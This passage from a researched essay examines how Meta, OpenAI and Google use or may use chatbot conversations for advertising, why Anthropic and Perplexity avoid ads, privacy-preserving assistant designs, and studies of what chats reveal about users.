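On this view, a chat is one more signal among the many that Meta already collects, and users who accept ads based on their likes have no special reason to object. The argument is reasonable for an interest in hiking but less reasonable for the other things people mention when they ask about it. A like shows an interest in one thing, while somebody who wants an easy trail may explain that they are recovering from an operation or have just separated from the friend who used to drive.

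Meta says it does not show people ads based on their conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Users can opt out of the wider use of their chats only by not talking to Meta AI. They can adjust which ads they see through their ad preferences, but Meta still uses their chats as a signal. At launch, Meta excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from this use of chats.

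OpenAI gives users more control, since Ana can stop it from using her past chats. But Meta's rule on sensitive subjects limits how chats are used to choose ads, so a chat about a rash should not lead to an ad for skin cream anywhere. OpenAI's rule covers only where ads appear, and its help page has no equivalent rule against using the chat about the rash to choose an ad beside a different chat. Both rules depend on software that recognizes sensitive subjects, and it could miss the operation mentioned halfway through a question about trails.

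Meta's change also shows the limits of keeping ads apart from answers. The hiking boots appear on Instagram, in a different app from the conversation, and the assistant's reply may be perfectly impartial, but the chat has still become part of an advertising profile.

### What advertisers send back

OpenAI's privacy promise covers information that leaves the company, but since the spring of 2026 OpenAI has been receiving more information from advertisers. It launched its pixel and the Conversions API, which lets advertisers report conversions from their own servers, shortly before it introduced per-click pricing in May.

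If Ana clicks on the moving company's ad and books a van, either tool lets OpenAI connect the booking with the ad. The Conversions API can work even if her browser blocks the pixel. The moving company sees only totals, such as 30 bookings from 1,000 clicks.

By October, advertisers could also send such reports from their existing customer databases. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) names Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp as companies whose software helps advertisers do this. It also names ten firms that work out which ad deserves credit for a sale.

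OpenAI presents all this partly as a benefit to users. In its May announcement, it argued that stronger signals help it show more relevant ads and make its systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". This is plausible, because an ad that many people click but nobody buys from is probably annoying or misleading, and conversion data help the system detect such ads.

They also help it identify which people are ready to spend. Suppose the 1,000 clicks came from two kinds of chat. In 200 of them the user mentioned a deadline, and 20 of those users (10%) booked. In the other 800 the user mentioned no deadline, and 10 (1.25%) booked. If a booking is worth $80 to the company, a click from someone with a deadline is worth $8 on average and a click from anyone else is worth $1. A system that bids for conversions will therefore learn to target people in a hurry.

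The system finds that urgency is valuable by comparing chats with sales, so no one at OpenAI has to decide that it is. It would find the same of money worries or loneliness if they predicted sales and the rules allowed it to use them. In this example, Ana's deadline is in the current chat, so a contextual ad captures all of its value. If she had mentioned it only last week, the provider would have needed her past chats, and the conversion data would have shown how much value it was losing without them. A provider can track conversions without keeping profiles, but tracking lets it measure how much profiles would earn.

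Some measurement needs much less personal data. An advertiser can find out how many sales would have happened anyway by running ads in some regions and not in others. If bookings rise by 12% in the regions with ads and by 5% elsewhere, and the regions are otherwise alike, the ads account for roughly 7 points of the increase. The advertiser needs only total sales per region. OpenAI is exploring such experiments with the measurement firms Haus, Measured and WorkMagic, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*. These experiments can show whether ads work but can't help the ad system choose what to show Ana, so they are unlikely to replace the pixel.

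### How the terms changed during 2026

OpenAI left itself plenty of room in February. It wrote that it would add new "formats, objectives and buying models" over time, a sentence that Battelle compared to a hole wide enough for a truck. It then used much of that room within the year:

| | February 2026 | By the fall of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which ad comes first | The one most relevant to the chat | Depends on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other factors |
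| What advertisers pay for | Views | Views or clicks, with the option of bidding for conversions |
| What advertisers learn | Totals such as views and clicks | Also total conversions |
| How advertisers can aim ads | OpenAI matches ads to topics, past chats and ad activity | Also context hints, targeting by place and platform, and custom audiences |
| Who may see ads | Logged-in adults in the United States | Also people who are not logged in, and users in many other countries |
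| Where ads appear | Below answers | Also beside images while ChatGPT is making them, as a test |
| Regulated products | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" | Some health and finance advertisers allowed, but not near sensitive chats |

The change in the first row means that bids now affect which ad a user sees, so OpenAI can no longer tell users that the first ad is simply the most relevant one. In the earlier auction example, the moving company had a 2% chance of a click and the furniture shop 1.2%. If that chance measures relevance, the moving company comes first under the February rule, whatever the shop is willing to pay. When bids also count, the shop can win by bidding more than $6.67 per click against the moving company's $4. Relevance still matters a great deal, because the shop has to outbid its rival by two thirds to make up for being less relevant. Google's search ads have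 long used a similar compromise.

Custom audiences could matter more for privacy. On Facebook, an advertiser creates one by uploading a list of its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to user accounts. OpenAI lists the feature in its August post but doesn't explain how its version works. If it resembles Facebook's, the moving company could upload a list of everyone who had asked for a quote without booking, and Ana might see its ad because of something she did on another website. OpenAI could require long lists to keep its promise to prevent narrow targeting, but using data from other websites would be harder to reconcile with its help page, which describes ads as relying on "information that stays within ChatGPT".

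OpenAI loosened its rules on ads for regulated products in stages. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August. OpenAI also changed its description of the chats that ads should avoid, from topics like "health" in February to "personal health" on the current help page. Both wordings cover a question about Ana's own rash, but a general question about which sunscreens last longest may fall only under the first. That question would be a natural place for a skin cream company to advertise.

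None of this strictly broke a promise. OpenAI had described the February terms as terms for a test, and it separately listed three commitments that it said would always remain true: ChatGPT's answers would stay independent, conversations would stay private, and people would keep meaningful control over their experience.

OpenAI has kept its privacy commitment as it meant it. Under its stated policy, advertisers still receive totals, not chats. It has so far withheld prompt-level reports from them, even though search advertisers are used to seeing which searches led to their ads. When users choose to talk to a business, as in a test of sponsored agents that began in September, the business can see the messages they send it.

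Users have also kept control over whether they see ads, although free users may now have to give up more to avoid them. Under the February announcement, they could avoid ads by accepting fewer messages a day. According to the current help page, they may also lose image generation and deep research, a tool for longer investigations. Plus and Pro, the more expensive subscriptions, remain free of ads.

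Most of the public evidence so far on whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers is OpenAI's own description of its system. The company reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. People can also trust a biased answer if they don't notice the bias. Researchers outside the company have begun to collect their own evidence. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined on a large scale who sees the ads. Outsiders can record the ads and answers that users receive, but only OpenAI can check which past chats helped to choose an ad.

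Ten months is a short trial compared with the nine years Google kept DoubleClick's data separate. In that time, OpenAI has kept the promises that users can easily check, such as labels on ads and ad-free subscriptions. The terms it changed were mostly ones that advertisers care about and users rarely read, and nearly all the changes favored advertisers. The critics would have predicted that pattern, but it also fits a company that started cautiously and meant to build an ordinary advertising business kept separate from its answers. It will be hard to tell which explanation is right until keeping one of the three permanent promises costs OpenAI a lot of money.

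## The case for assistants without advertising

Anthropic sells no ads, so it doesn't have to show that ads stay apart from its answers. On February 4, 2026, the company promised that users of its assistant Claude would see no sponsored links beside their chats, no answers influenced by advertisers, and no product placements they hadn't asked for. OpenAI's test began five days later. Some of the reasons Anthropic gives in *Claude is a space to think* apply even to ads that are clearly labeled and don't affect the answer, so Anthropic would still object if OpenAI kept all its promises.

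### An adviser with a second client

The first reason is how much people confide in an assistant. Anthropic analyzed chats with Claude and found that an appreciable portion were about sensitive or deeply personal matters that people might discuss with a trusted adviser, though it gave no figure. An ad for a dating app below a chat about a divorce would be in poor taste even if the provider had stored nothing about the user.

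An assistant also gives advice, while a search engine mostly gives lists. If Ana searches for movers, she gets a page of links, some labeled as ads, and she knows from experience to compare them. If she asks an assistant, she may get a single recommendation with reasons that fit her budget. She would struggle to tell that someone had paid for it.

One argument against advertising is that it divides an assistant's loyalty. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would go through the likely causes, such as stress, habits or the bedroom. If ads pay for the assistant, its provider also gains when the chat leads to a purchase. Helping the user and making a sale are often compatible, since some people do need a new mattress. But the best advice may be to drink less coffee in the evening, and a mattress company has no reason to pay for that. A financial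 adviser who earns commissions from a fund has the same problem, because the client can't easily tell whether the advice is honest.

OpenAI hides advertisers from ChatGPT, but advertising income could still shape the model. Suppose a company tests two new versions of its assistant and users like them equally, but the second earns 3% more from ads because its answers mention more products. If managers release the second version, the assistant's answers will be closer to what advertisers want, even though no advertiser paid for a recommendation. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chooses its models this way. Anthropic argues more generally that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behavior, so adding an advertising goal could have unpredictable results.

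Anthropic also objects to ads that only appear beside the answer, because they reward the provider for keeping people in the chat, while the most useful conversation may be short. It accepts that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but rejects them too, arguing that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it. Critics base the same argument on Google and Facebook, and its strength depends on those precedents.

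### What Anthropic gains by abstaining

Anthropic gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, partly because businesses that pay for a coding assistant don't want ads in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and came from subscriptions and from customers who pay for each use of its models.

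Anthropic also has fewer consumers to show ads to. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that in June 2026 ChatGPT had 50% of American prompts across seven assistants, Gemini had 30%, and Claude and the other four shared the remaining 20% (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

The promise is also useful for marketing. Anthropic bought Super Bowl commercials that ended with the words "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a man asks for fitness advice and gets a sales pitch for insoles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to laughing but called the campaign "clearly dishonest", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Altman had a point, because the commercial showed an ad inside an answer, which OpenAI's principles rule out.

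Each company's position on advertising suits its business. OpenAI, which has a huge number of free users to fund, argues that ads are compatible with trust, while Anthropic, which needs to win paying customers, argues that they are not. Either argument could still be right, but neither company has yet had to act against its own interest to honor its position.

### Refusing ads on principle and refusing them for now

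A company that refuses ads for now is relying on a business forecast, which can change, whereas reasons of principle would still hold if ads became very profitable.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, was among the first AI startups to test ads, in 2024, and began to remove them late in 2025. An executive told the Financial Times that with ads "a user would just start doubting everything", and that Perplexity therefore didn't see them as a "fruitful thing to focus on right now", according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity's retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models*. The company says it is in the "accuracy business" and sells plans for $20 to $200 a month, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*.

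Perplexity avoids ads out of concern that they would make users distrust its answers, and evidence could show that concern to be wrong. If ads have left trust in ChatGPT intact, as OpenAI reports, Perplexity's reason no longer holds. Most of Anthropic's reasoning still would, because the sleepless user in its example could trust the assistant completely and still get worse advice.

Anthropic rejects advertising on principle, but its commitment allows for a change. It wrote, "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons." This is a promise to explain a change, and Google's 2016 policy change would arguably have met that standard. The pressure to change could grow, since Anthropic has committed to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and has applied to sell shares to the public.

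Anthropic's legal structure provides some protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The trust resembles the one Hitzig proposed for users' data, but its purpose is much broader, namely the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could decide that ads serve this purpose by paying for wider access, as OpenAI says of its own mission.

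### How Google's position on Gemini moved

Google has never said that ads would be wrong in an assistant. In December 2025 the trade magazine Adweek reported that Google had told advertising clients to expect ads in the Gemini app in 2026. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, called the report inaccurate and said there were "no current plans" for ads in the app, according to Schoon's *Google says there are 'no plans' to put ads*. Marketers immediately noticed the word "current", according to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*.

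Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, repeated in January that there were no plans for ads in Gemini. Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice president, later told WIRED that Google was "not ruling them out" and called it a matter of priorities. In late April, Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, told investors that Google was open to ads in the app. Android Authority's *Gemini's clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reports that formats that worked in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, could carry over to Gemini.

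By the end of November, Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build those ads. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes the job listing, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found. The director's team would develop models that combine clues from several messages to tell when a user may want to buy something, then match the user with advertisers' offers. Paid content is to be clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau asked about the listing, Google changed "Ads" in the job title to "Monetization" but left the description unchanged. It declined to comment and pointed to what it had said in April. Officially, Google is still only open to the idea, and it has not announced a date or said whether subscribers would see ads.

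The US Department of Justice has published internal Google notes that help explain the shift. One participant thought Search could keep its traffic, lose it to Gemini, or lose it to ChatGPT, and that Google should support Gemini because losing traffic to ChatGPT would be the worst outcome. Another thought the loss was inevitable and wanted to "accelerate monetizing Gemini with Ads ASAP". When someone asks an ad-free Gemini about mattresses instead of searching for them, Google loses the chance to show an ad. Anthropic has no search engine, so it doesn't lose search ad revenue when people use Claude instead.

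### What Google may do with Personal Intelligence

The ads in the job listing would need only the current chat. Google also has a feature, Personal Intelligence, that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. When it launched in January, Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, described standing in line at a tire shop while Gemini found the minivan's license plate in a photo and suggested tires suited to the family's road trips. The feature is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. Google does not train its models directly on users' inboxes or photo libraries, but it does train on their prompts and Gemini's replies after filtering out personal data.

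Woodward didn't mention ads in the post but did warn that some inferred attributes would be wrong. For example, Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user goes there because their son plays.

Google promised in 2017 not to use the contents of Gmail to personalize ads, and in 2021 it said the same of Gmail, Photos and Drive, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). On October 16, 2026, Google changed its privacy policy so that the promise no longer covers people who choose to make such data available to "other Google services that support personalized ads". *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) shows the old and new sentences side by side.

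Suppose Ana connects Gmail so that Search can suggest restaurants near a hotel she has booked. Google may now also use the booking to choose her ads, although it says it won't give advertisers her name or email address without permission. Sood (2026) pointed out in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that Google may keep what it saved from the booking email even after she disconnects Gmail and deletes the original.

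For now, the change matters most in AI Mode, which already carries ads. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) is about that product, but the exception doesn't name a product. If Google puts personalized ads in the Gemini app, the exception will cover them without another change to the policy. As with DoubleClick in 2016, Google has asked for users' consent, but a person who connects an inbox to get restaurant tips may not realize that doing so also affects ads.

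### Building assistants that can't be mined

Promises about ads depend on what a company's managers want. But engineers can also build an assistant so that its provider has few or no readable chats to mine, even if the managers later change their minds.

The simplest way to keep chats from the provider is to run the model on the user's own phone. This works unless the app uploads the chats for some other reason, but a phone can hold only a small model. If each parameter, a number the model learns in training, uses 4 bits, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up 500 gigabytes. A good phone has perhaps 12 gigabytes of working memory. A model that fits on a phone could shorten an email, but it would give worse advice about a rash than a large model would.

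Confidential computing lets a larger model run on servers whose operator can't see the data they process. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. The phone first gets a statement, signed by the server's hardware, that identifies the software the server is running. If that software appears in a public log of approved software, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can open it. The server sends back a reply and deletes the data. Apple's engineers can't log in to watch. The request also travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker who controlled one server would struggle to steer a particular user's requests to it.

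In the two-year example from the critics' case, the manager in year two would have no archive to use under this design. The company could still start collecting future chats, but it would have to release new software to do so, and outside researchers who examine the public log could find out.

The protection is weaker against an operator who tampers with its own machines. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD servers. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running it always has. Apple uses its own chips, so the attack doesn't directly apply, but users still have to trust Apple to design those chips honestly.

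Encrypted chat services offer a third approach. In a messaging app such as Signal, the server passes along messages that only the two people talking can read, but a chatbot's server is one of the two parties and has to process the text to produce a reply. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts saved chats with a key that Proton doesn't hold. Its servers still process each new message in readable form, and users rely on Proton's promise not to log it. Confer, created by Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, closes this gap with confidential computing. At launch, it charged $35 a month for unlimited use.

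| Design | Who might still read Ana's chats | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the phone | Someone who gets into her phone | Weaker answers, and more use of memory and battery |
| Confidential computing | An operator or attacker who defeats the hardware | Specialized servers, and few logs for fixing faults or catching abuse |
| Encrypted storage alone | The provider, while it produces each reply | Ana may lose her saved chats if she loses her key |

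These designs limit mining but don't rule out ads. A phone could download a list of ads and choose one itself, as the Brave web browser does, without revealing the reason for the choice. A provider without ads can also keep a very large archive of conversations. Anthropic learned how personal people's chats with Claude are by analyzing them, which is much harder for a provider that keeps no chats.

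### Who pays, and what a subscription business still wants

The main objection to ad-free assistants is that many people can't pay for one. Altman raised it in his reply to the Super Bowl commercials, complaining that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. Claude does have a free plan, so the objection depends on how good a free plan can be without ads.

Suppose a free user costs the provider $1 a month, and a subscriber brings in $10 a month beyond the cost of serving them. If one person in 25 subscribes, each subscriber's $10 goes toward the $24 cost of serving 24 free users. The provider is short by $14, or about 58 cents per free user. At the $60 per thousand views that OpenAI first charged advertisers, showing each free user ten ads a month would cover the shortfall.

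Without ads, the provider has to accept the loss on free users, cover it with profits from business customers, or give free users less. Anthropic says it invests in smaller models to keep its free plan good, and that it may consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices. It has also trained educators in more than 60 countries and gives nonprofits a discount, but these programs mostly reach institutions and would do little for Ana. Google gave free users less in October, when it limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three models they could use before. It gave no reason. The objection is therefore strongest for a service with a billion free users, and weaker for a company like Anthropic that earns a lot from businesses.

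The other objection is that a provider without ads still profits from knowing its users. It can train on their chats, and in 2025 Anthropic began keeping the chats of users who allow this training for up to five years. Memory also makes subscribers more likely to renew. A provider could even use profiles to set prices. It could offer a discount to a subscriber whose chats suggested that she was about to cancel for lack of money, and withhold it from one whose chats showed that he couldn't do his job without the assistant.

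Shopping could also bring back revenue from third parties. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, provided the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. Its statement doesn't address whether Anthropic may take a commission from the shop. If it did, it would earn more when the sleepless user bought a mattress through Claude than when they gave up coffee.

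## Whether a chat reveals more than a search history

In warning about ChatGPT's archive, Hitzig assumes that people tell a chatbot things their searches never revealed. The best available comparison found chats and searches about equally revealing for the broad categories advertisers have used for decades, such as age, gender and income. But people explain themselves more in chats, often stating their reasons, limits and worries, so the provider has less to infer.

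### What searches, likes and posts gave away

In August 2006 AOL, then one of the largest American internet companies, published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to use. It had replaced the customers' names with numbers, but within days New York Times reporters identified number 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people named Arnold. The reporters had to do legwork to identify one person, and nobody measured how many of the other customers they could have identified.

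In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that software could infer personal traits in bulk from Facebook likes. They used the likes of about 58,000 American volunteers and checked the guesses against the volunteers' profiles and questionnaires. Given one Black and one white user, their model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure was 88% for gay and straight men, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 60% for users whose parents had or hadn't separated before the user turned 21. Choosing between two people is easier than labeling one, so the model would do worse in practice. Each extra guess cost almost nothing, but the researchers first needed thousands of people who would share both their likes and the right answers.

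Language models can infer personal details from text without a human reader. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, occupation, location and income. The best model, GPT-4, agreed with people who had read the same comments about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed. The Reddit users themselves did not supply the correct answers, so the study is good evidence that a model can replace a careful reader, but weaker evidence that the inferences of either are correct.

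Even the ads a person sees can reveal information about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used 435,000 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers, who had also completed a questionnaire. Given a user's whole ad history, a model identified gender correctly 76% of the time. It picked the right one of seven age brackets for 41% of users and the right party for 42%, compared with about 15% and 20% for random guesses based on national statistics. It picked the right one of twelve income brackets for 9%, which was close to chance. The models cost about 1/200 as much as human annotators.

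In 2022, while volunteers were still collecting these ads, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target people by political belief. The ads can still reflect users' politics because the delivery system learns which users respond to which ads. A browser extension that can read the page could therefore recover part of a profile that the platform never shared.

### The same people's chats and searches compared

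These studies used different people, attributes and scoring, so their figures can't settle whether chats reveal more. Zaman and Garimella came closer. Of their donors, 212 people in India also handed over their Google searches and YouTube histories and answered questions about their religion, education, income and vote. The researchers gave each person's records to the same model, one source at a time, and scored its guesses from 0 to 1:

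| Attribute | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The score, called F1, combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of people it puts in the group who belong there. From the chats, the model found 53% of the women, and 80% of the people it labeled as women were women, which gives an F1 of 0.63. The table averages the F1 scores for all the groups, weighted by group size. Since 174 of the 212 donors were men, a model that always guessed "man" would score 0.74 on gender.

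Chats were best for inferring age, education and voting, while searches were best for gender, religion and income. Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance in a group of this size. Searches had their clearest advantage on religion, because people look up prayers and rituals on YouTube, while such clues in their chats are spread over many more topics.

The comparison put chats at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers had removed chat messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and apparently didn't do the same to the searches. Searches predicted gender and religion better, but a real provider has the whole chat log and would probably infer both more accurately than the researchers could. Google searches also predicted income better, and the filter didn't target income.

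Google has both search histories and chats from people who use Search and Gemini. Each can fill gaps in the other, which matters more to Google than which one reveals more. OpenAI has no comparable search history to add to its chats.

### What people add when they chat

If Ana had taken her three questions to a search engine, she would probably have typed something like "itchy rash elbows cream", "monthly budget template" and "cheap neighborhoods Denver good schools". Her search history would show the rash, the move and the interest in schools. It probably wouldn't show her take-home pay, or that she is saving for a deposit and can't afford a doctor this month. She gives the assistant these details because they get her a better answer, and a search engine would have done little with them.

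People's chats contain a lot of personal information. In Zaman and Garimella's 1.24 million messages, users rarely stated their age or gender. Jobs and education, habits, location and money together accounted for 61% of the messages with personal information. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied a different group, 300 American and European users who donated about 138,000 conversations. Personal data appeared in 35% of those conversations, and health was the most common topic, at 10%, followed by finance.

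In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations from the same Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan chats. They defined it broadly, and the most common kind was a user mentioning age, gender or job to put a health or fitness question in context. They rated the privacy risk high or extreme in about 3.6% of all conversations, for example because a user described a stigmatized illness or named a hospital.

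Personality is harder to infer than circumstances. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. They trained small language models to place each user at one of three levels on five standard traits, and compared the results with a psychological test. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the models were right at most 61% of the time, did better with longer histories, and did poorly on conscientiousness. Intimate chats were the most revealing. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy on extraversion was 44% better than the baseline, which would raise a baseline of 40% to about 58%.

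A chatbot can infer more about people by asking them questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4 chatbot guessed people's personalities after talking to them. Its guesses had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's actual traits when it was instructed to draw out relevant information, but only 0.22 when its instructions put more weight on natural conversation. Squaring these correlations shows that the guesses accounted for about 20% of the differences between people in the first case and 5% in the second.

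Ordinary assistants ask questions too, usually to give a better answer. Karnam and colleagues found that users accepted a suggestion from ChatGPT or supplied information it had requested in about 11% of conversations at the start of the period they studied and almost 50% by the end. Memory may also encourage people to open up. In an experiment that followed users over time, *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people whose assistant had memory shared more opinions and personal experiences than a control group. A search engine that returns a page of links gives people much less reason to elaborate.

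Uploaded files add facts the user never thought about sharing. If Ana uploads her lease and asks whether she can leave early, the provider also gets her full name, her address, her rent and probably her landlord's name.

Chats also reveal information about other people. In Karnam and colleagues' data, details about family and friends were the second most common kind of personal data, just behind locations. When Ana mentions that her brother is lending her his van, the provider learns something harmless about a man who never agreed to its terms. If she asks how to talk to him about his drinking, it learns something he may not have told anyone. A search for "how to help an alcoholic" would not show that she meant her brother.

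### What ChatGPT puts in its memory

Most of what people tell a chatbot stays in long logs, but memory puts some of it in a short list. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of the entries. Of all the entries, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained special category data, mostly about health. About half described the user's state of mind, usually something the user wanted.

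OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. Even so, ChatGPT's memory contained health information for 35% of the participants.

Few of the entries were strictly inferences. A language model that compared them with each user's history rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased and another 14% as logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak or no support, although some came from uploaded files the model didn't have. In other cases, ChatGPT overreached. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it stored that the user likes Nirvana. It also saved a change of occupation for what appears to have been a fictional character.

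Zaman and Hoque, who studied 7,051 memory entries from 766 of their donors, worry more that memory omits when things happened. They argue that it presents passing complaints as permanent traits. For example, someone asks about a cough and a fever, and long after they recover, the entry still describes a user with a persistent cough.

Their examples support this, but their counts suggest it is not the usual pattern. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in the chats and only 4% of those in memory. The share of memory entries with a high or extreme privacy risk was 3.6%, the same as for conversations. The most sensitive material therefore doesn't seem to be more common in memory than in chats, but memory makes whatever it saves easier to find and reuse.

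All these entries come from an older version of memory, in which ChatGPT saved individual facts as people chatted. OpenAI has since introduced a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that builds a picture of the user from many conversations. Combining scattered remarks would let a system infer things the user never said, so the proportion of inferred attributes may well be higher now.

### What users recognize and what surprises them

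Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws conclusions from a person's ChatGPT history, then had 18 regular users judge 215 of those conclusions. Half had stood out to the user, and the tool had flagged the other half as especially sensitive. The users rated 77% of the 215 as accurate.

*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026) reports a similar result from a simpler test. Fifteen Japanese subscribers asked ChatGPT to profile them from past conversations, and they rated 71% to 72% of its inferences 5 or 6 out of 6. One of the two models tested gave no gender for six participants and no place of origin for seven, but it described everyone's personality and values.

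In both studies, the only check was the user's own opinion. That is reasonable for a question like where someone lives but doubtful for personality, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality profiles, and they rated the profiles highly even though everyone had received the same text. The studies that used surveys or psychological tests are the better guide, and they found lower accuracy for age and personality.

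Monteiro and colleagues' participants were mostly curious about the conclusions they were shown, and rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for conclusions that participants found both intrusive and surprising. When one woman read that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected anyone to reach it from what she had typed.

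Such surprises are a problem for any system that relies on consent. A user can decide not to mention an illness, but she can't easily prevent an inference she doesn't expect. *Beyond PII* (2025) tested this by asking people to predict what a model could infer from short texts and then to rewrite the texts to prevent those inferences. People struggled to anticipate the inferences.

Participants also cared about who would use the conclusions. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used them to improve conversations and 2.58 when advertisers used them to target ads. The study didn't ask about an arrangement like OpenAI's, which falls between the two because the company uses what it knows to choose ads and advertisers never see that information.

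### When the guess is wrong

Thelma Arnold's searches included hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, one of whom was trying to quit smoking. A profile based on those searches would have wrongly attributed several of her friends' illnesses to her.

Chats, like searches, may not be about the person typing. People ask on behalf of a parent or a friend, sometimes without saying so, and they test the assistant with made-up cases. Role-play was the main topic of 6.4% of the conversations in Karnam and colleagues' data. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the tool mistook a detail in it for a fact about the participant.

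Researchers can make this mistake too. When Zaman and Garimella had a model sort personal messages by type, they told it to assume that people were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. This probably inflates some of their categories, such as physical health, and a provider that made the same assumption would make the same errors in its profiles.

Other errors come from stereotypes. The model in Zaman and Garimella's main test treated technical subjects as a sign of being male, Western and young, which helps explain why it mistook half of the women for men. It also placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and didn't identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Advertisers can tolerate random errors, but these repeatedly affect the same people. Every company that uses a similar model could misclassify a woman who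 writes software, and she might never see ads for jobs or health services aimed at women.

Wrong guesses about sensitive matters can also do harm that correct ones wouldn't. If Ana asks about debt collectors because a friend has received a threatening letter, she may start seeing ads for expensive loans. If she shares a computer, someone else who sees the ads may wrongly conclude that she is in debt.

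### How far the evidence reaches

Much of the best-known research didn't use chats. Staab and colleagues used public Reddit comments, whose writers knew that strangers could read them. Other researchers have had a language model write comments for invented people, known as synthetic users. This lets researchers know the right answers in advance, but an invented person may give away more clues than a real one.

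Donated logs are much closer to what a provider holds, but they come from people who agreed to hand over their histories for a small payment ($5 in the study by Karnam and colleagues). People with a lot to hide probably declined, so the studies may understate how much sensitive material there is. But the donors were mostly young and used ChatGPT heavily, so the models had more text to analyze than an occasional user would provide.

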